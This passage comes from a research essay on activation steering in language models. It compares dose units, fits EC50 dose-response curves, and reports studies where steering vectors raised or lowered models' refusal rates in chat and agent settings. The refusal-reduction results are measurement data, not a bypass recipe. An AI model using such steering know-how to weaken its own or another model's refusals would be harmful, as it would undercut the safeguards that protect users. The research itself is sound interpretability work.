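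The unit alone can't be credited with removing the trend, because the score also changed. The first analysis had scored only the probability of the target's first token. In a follow-up, the researchers kept the new score and combined raw or normalized doses with fixed or selected settings. None of the four combinations showed a significant trend, not even raw doses at fixed settings, so the better score may have been enough to remove it.

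A fixed normalized dose also gave erratic results. The table shows the share of concepts that passed a test in Qwen3 models. A concept passed if its vector favoured the target, the control's vector did the reverse, and random vectors did neither.

| Setting | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push as long as the norm, two thirds of the way through the model | 50% | 88% | 25% | 50% | 25% |
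| Layer and strength selected for each model | 71% | 100% | 79% | 79% | 75% |

The rows aren't strictly comparable, because the second used more concepts. Still, the first row shows that normalizing a dose doesn't guarantee that it's a good one. A steering vector as long as the activation is a very strong push, and the effect peaked at lower doses and then declined. The layer was also a poor choice, because steering worked best at a layer about 80% of the way through every model, and the effect of a normalized dose varied sharply from layer to layer.

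Large differences between models remained even when settings were chosen for each model separately. The gain in log-probability was 22.9 in Gemma-2-27B but only 4.5 in Llama-70B. These figures come from a coarser search, but a fivefold difference is unlikely to come from the unit used to measure the dose.

### Dose-response curves and EC50

To find out whether a mismatch comes from the dose or from the response, a user can measure the effect at many doses and fit a curve. Pharmacologists describe such curves by two quantities. Efficacy is the maximum effect, E. Potency is how small a dose is enough, and its usual measure is the EC50, the dose that produces half the maximum effect. A common form of the curve is

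effect = E · αˢ / (EC50ˢ + αˢ)

where s sets the steepness. Suppose that in chat E is 80 points, EC50 is 10 and s is 2. The table adds two imaginary new settings. In A the EC50 doubles to 20, and in B the maximum falls to 32.

| Dose | Effect in chat | Effect in A | A divided by chat | Effect in B | B divided by chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16 | 4.7 | 0.29 | 6.4 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 40 | 16 | 0.40 | 16 | 0.40 |
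| 20 | 64 | 40 | 0.63 | 25.6 | 0.40 |
| 40 | 75 | 64 | 0.85 | 30 | 0.40 |

At a dose of 10, the gain ratio is 0.40 in both settings, so testing only that dose can't distinguish them. Doubling the dose restores the full effect in A, but no dose restores it in B. Because a wrong unit only rescales the dose axis, it can cause the kind of difference seen in A but not the kind seen in B.

Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, fitted curves of this kind to test whether a dose chosen in chat still works when the model acts as an agent. The agent received the same requests inside a longer prompt that described tools and required a fixed answer format. The steering vectors made the models refuse more or fewer requests, and each setting used about 200 requests.

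| Model and goal | EC50 in chat | EC50 as agent | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, more refusal | 4.84 | 5.85 | +21% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, more refusal | 17.8 | 17.5 | −1% |
| OLMo-2-7B, less refusal | 17.9 | 12.4 | −31% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, more refusal | 33.0 | 20.6 | −37% |
| Gemma-3-12B, more refusal | 2,320 | 1,434 | −38% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, less refusal | 17.0 | 6.2 | −64% |

The maximum effects agreed to within 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1, so most of the change looks like case A. For all five curves Pinto tested, shifting the chat curve along the dose axis matched the agent data better than rescaling its height. The agreement on maximum effects is weaker evidence where the goal was to reduce refusal, because both curves end near zero refusals regardless of how many there were at the start.

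The gain ratio varied with the dose, as in the imaginary example. With Qwen2.5-7B steered toward more refusal, it ranged from 10.05 to 0.84, so the agent looked far more sensitive than the chat model at one dose and less sensitive at another. The same reversal occurred in all five curves. At one dose each, Llama and Qwen2.5-7B had nearly equal ratios of 1.00 and 1.04, even though their EC50s had moved in opposite directions.

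Fitting a curve can give a misleading EC50 if high doses make the text incoherent. When OLMo-2-7B was steered towards refusal, the agent's score rose to 0.995 at a dose of 30 and fell to about zero at 43, where almost all the text had become incoherent. The fit included that collapse and gave an EC50 of 37, more than twice the chat value. Pinto excluded this result, which would otherwise have been the largest increase in the study.

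Pinto also tested whether differences in activation norm explain the shifts. Norms were 9% to 14% smaller in the agent setting in every case measured. If the relative norm dose, η, were the right unit, each EC50 should have fallen by the same percentage. The actual changes ranged from −64% to +21%, and in Llama, dividing by the norm widened the mismatch from 21% to 36%.

The evidence that EC50 shifts in both directions is weak, because only Llama's clearly rose, and that increase is not significant without the highest doses. The chat prompt also included an instruction encouraging compliance, which the agent prompt lacked, so the agent format may not be the only cause of the shifts. Even so, the norm does not account for the shifts, because the decreases alone varied far more than the norms did.

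### The same dose on different inputs

A dose that works on one question can fail on another. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) steered Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat on 40 sets of multiple-choice questions. They measured how steeply the preference for the target answer changed as the coefficient rose from −1.5 to 1.5. In several sets, raising the coefficient reduced that preference on nearly half the questions.

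Every question in a set received the same vector at the same strengths, so an error in the unit can't explain these reversals. Part of the variation came from the answer format. Some behaviours were easier to steer when the target answer was labelled A and others when it was labelled B, even though Tan and colleagues had balanced the labels when computing the vectors.

Average effects were more dependable. Vectors that worked well with the original prompts usually also worked when an added instruction encouraged or discouraged the behaviour, though somewhat less well on average. Behaviours that were easy to steer in one model also tended to be easy to steer in the other, which suggests that the response to steering depends partly on the behaviour.

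### How much a better unit could remove

The studies that compare models allow a rough estimate of how much dividing by the norm reduces the difference in dose between models. Since the doses differ by large factors, it makes sense to compare their logarithms. On that scale, reducing a 100-fold difference to a tenfold one would remove half of it.

| Comparison | Largest raw dose divided by smallest | After dividing by the norm | Share removed |
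|---|---|---|---|
| Pinto, EC50 in chat, six curves | 479 | 21.7 | 50% |
| The same without Gemma-3-12B | 6.8 | 2.7 | 49% |
| Llama and Gemma autoencoder features, high end of the ranges | 86 | 4.2 | 68% |
| The same, low end of the ranges | 25 | 1.2 | 94% |
| Dimakopoulos and colleagues, 12 best features in three models | 44 | 2.1 | 80% |

Accounting for the norm therefore removes about half to nearly all of the difference between models, and usually leaves a factor of 1 to 4. The last row is probably too favourable, because the screening at 0.4 and the upper limit of 0.75 kept the selected doses close together.

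Some of the remainder could still be due to the unit. In Pinto's data, Qwen2.5-7B has EC50s of 17.0 and 33.0 for its two goals, which differ by a factor of 1.9. Dividing both by the model's norm doesn't change that ratio. Units that depend on the steering direction, such as σ or the contrast, might reduce the difference.

A unit that resists outliers could help most with Gemma-3-12B, since adding this model raises the spread in normalized EC50 from 2.7 to 21.7. The norm varied by only about 5% from prompt to prompt, so noise doesn't explain the increase. A few huge coordinates could have inflated the norm, as they may have done for Gemma 3 in *Abstention is not Refusal*. An inflated norm would make Gemma's normalized EC50 too low, so this explanation fails if that value is the highest of the six rather than the lowest.

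Using a better unit for the dose helps much less within a single model. The norm changed by at most 14% between chat and agent prompts, while the EC50 fell by as much as 64%, and no change of unit would remove the wrong-way effects that Tan and colleagues found. Most of that variation comes from how the model responds to steering, so a user who moves to a new kind of prompt has to measure the effect again.
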